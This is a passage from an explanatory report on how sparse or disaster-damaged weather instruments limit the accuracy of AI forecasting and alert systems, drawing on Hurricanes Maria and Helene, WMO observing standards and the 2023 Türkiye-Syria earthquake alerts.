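Many countries have few weather instruments even before a disaster. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, has more than 190 members and sets minimum standards for their weather observations through its Global Basic Observing Network. NewsNext's *Data gaps hinder AI's disaster forecasting potential* (2026) reports that 65 members met the standard for surface stations by the third quarter of 2026, and about 32 met the standard for measurements higher in the atmosphere. It also describes large gaps over parts of Africa, Asia and the oceans.

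A shortage of instruments also makes errors harder to discover. Hurricane Maria struck Dominica as a Category 5 storm before it reached Puerto Rico. Pasch and colleagues found signs of considerable damage from storm surge or waves on Dominica, but no water level measurements are available from the island. Without a later reconstruction of the water levels, nobody can calculate how far a model's predictions were from the true values.

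Places with few instruments are more likely to have high error, but they do not necessarily lose more accuracy during a disaster. Accuracy falls much further only if the remaining instruments are both useful and vulnerable. A country without weather radar has no radar data to lose in a storm, and its forecasts may already depend on satellites, which the storm does not damage. The flood emulator tested in India scored so poorly even with weather forecasts that removing them did not lower its NSE.

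### What researchers have measured in live disasters

Official reports document the damage to instruments, but they rarely say what happened to an AI model that used the data. The evidence for each cause therefore has two parts:

| Cause | Evidence from real disasters | Evidence of lost model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The event damages instruments | Direct reports from Maria and Helene | Mostly simulated gaps |
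| Backups fail together | Shared power, communications and flood damage | Calculated or inferred |
| Errors come at decisive moments | Tide gauges that may have missed the peak | Simulated, with errors in training data |
| Extreme conditions coincide with poor data | Record floods and failed gauges in the same storm | Mostly separate tests of each |
| People have little time to respond | Delays of days to months | Inferred |
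| Instruments are sparse | Gaps in weather networks | Calculated or inferred |

The simulated losses of accuracy range from mild to severe. The search detectors found nobody in darkened images, but HealDA lost only a little accuracy when satellite data were missing, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* found that catastrophic failures were rare. AI hurricane forecasts have also done well in real storms. A disaster therefore does not always cause a large loss, especially when satellites or aircraft can still observe it.

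When a live system fails, the cause can be hard to identify. During the 2023 earthquakes near the Türkiye-Syria border, Google's Android alert system, which detects shaking with the motion sensors in people's phones, reportedly reached only some users. Conditions should have favoured it, according to the Earth-science magazine Eos (2024), because the area had many Android phones and most were probably lying still at night. Google had not published enough at the time for outsiders to tell whether the fault was in the model's training, the detection of the earthquake or the sending of alerts.

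An agency could measure the effect of missing data by saving exactly what its model received during a disaster, then running the model again with the readings it recovers later. The difference in error between the two runs would be the loss due to late or missing data. By 29 October 2024, NOAA had retrieved more than 80% of the data its Asheville centre missed after Helene (NOAA, 2024). This method works for readings that an instrument stored but could not send, but it can't measure the effect of readings that were never recorded, for example because a flood carried the gauge away.
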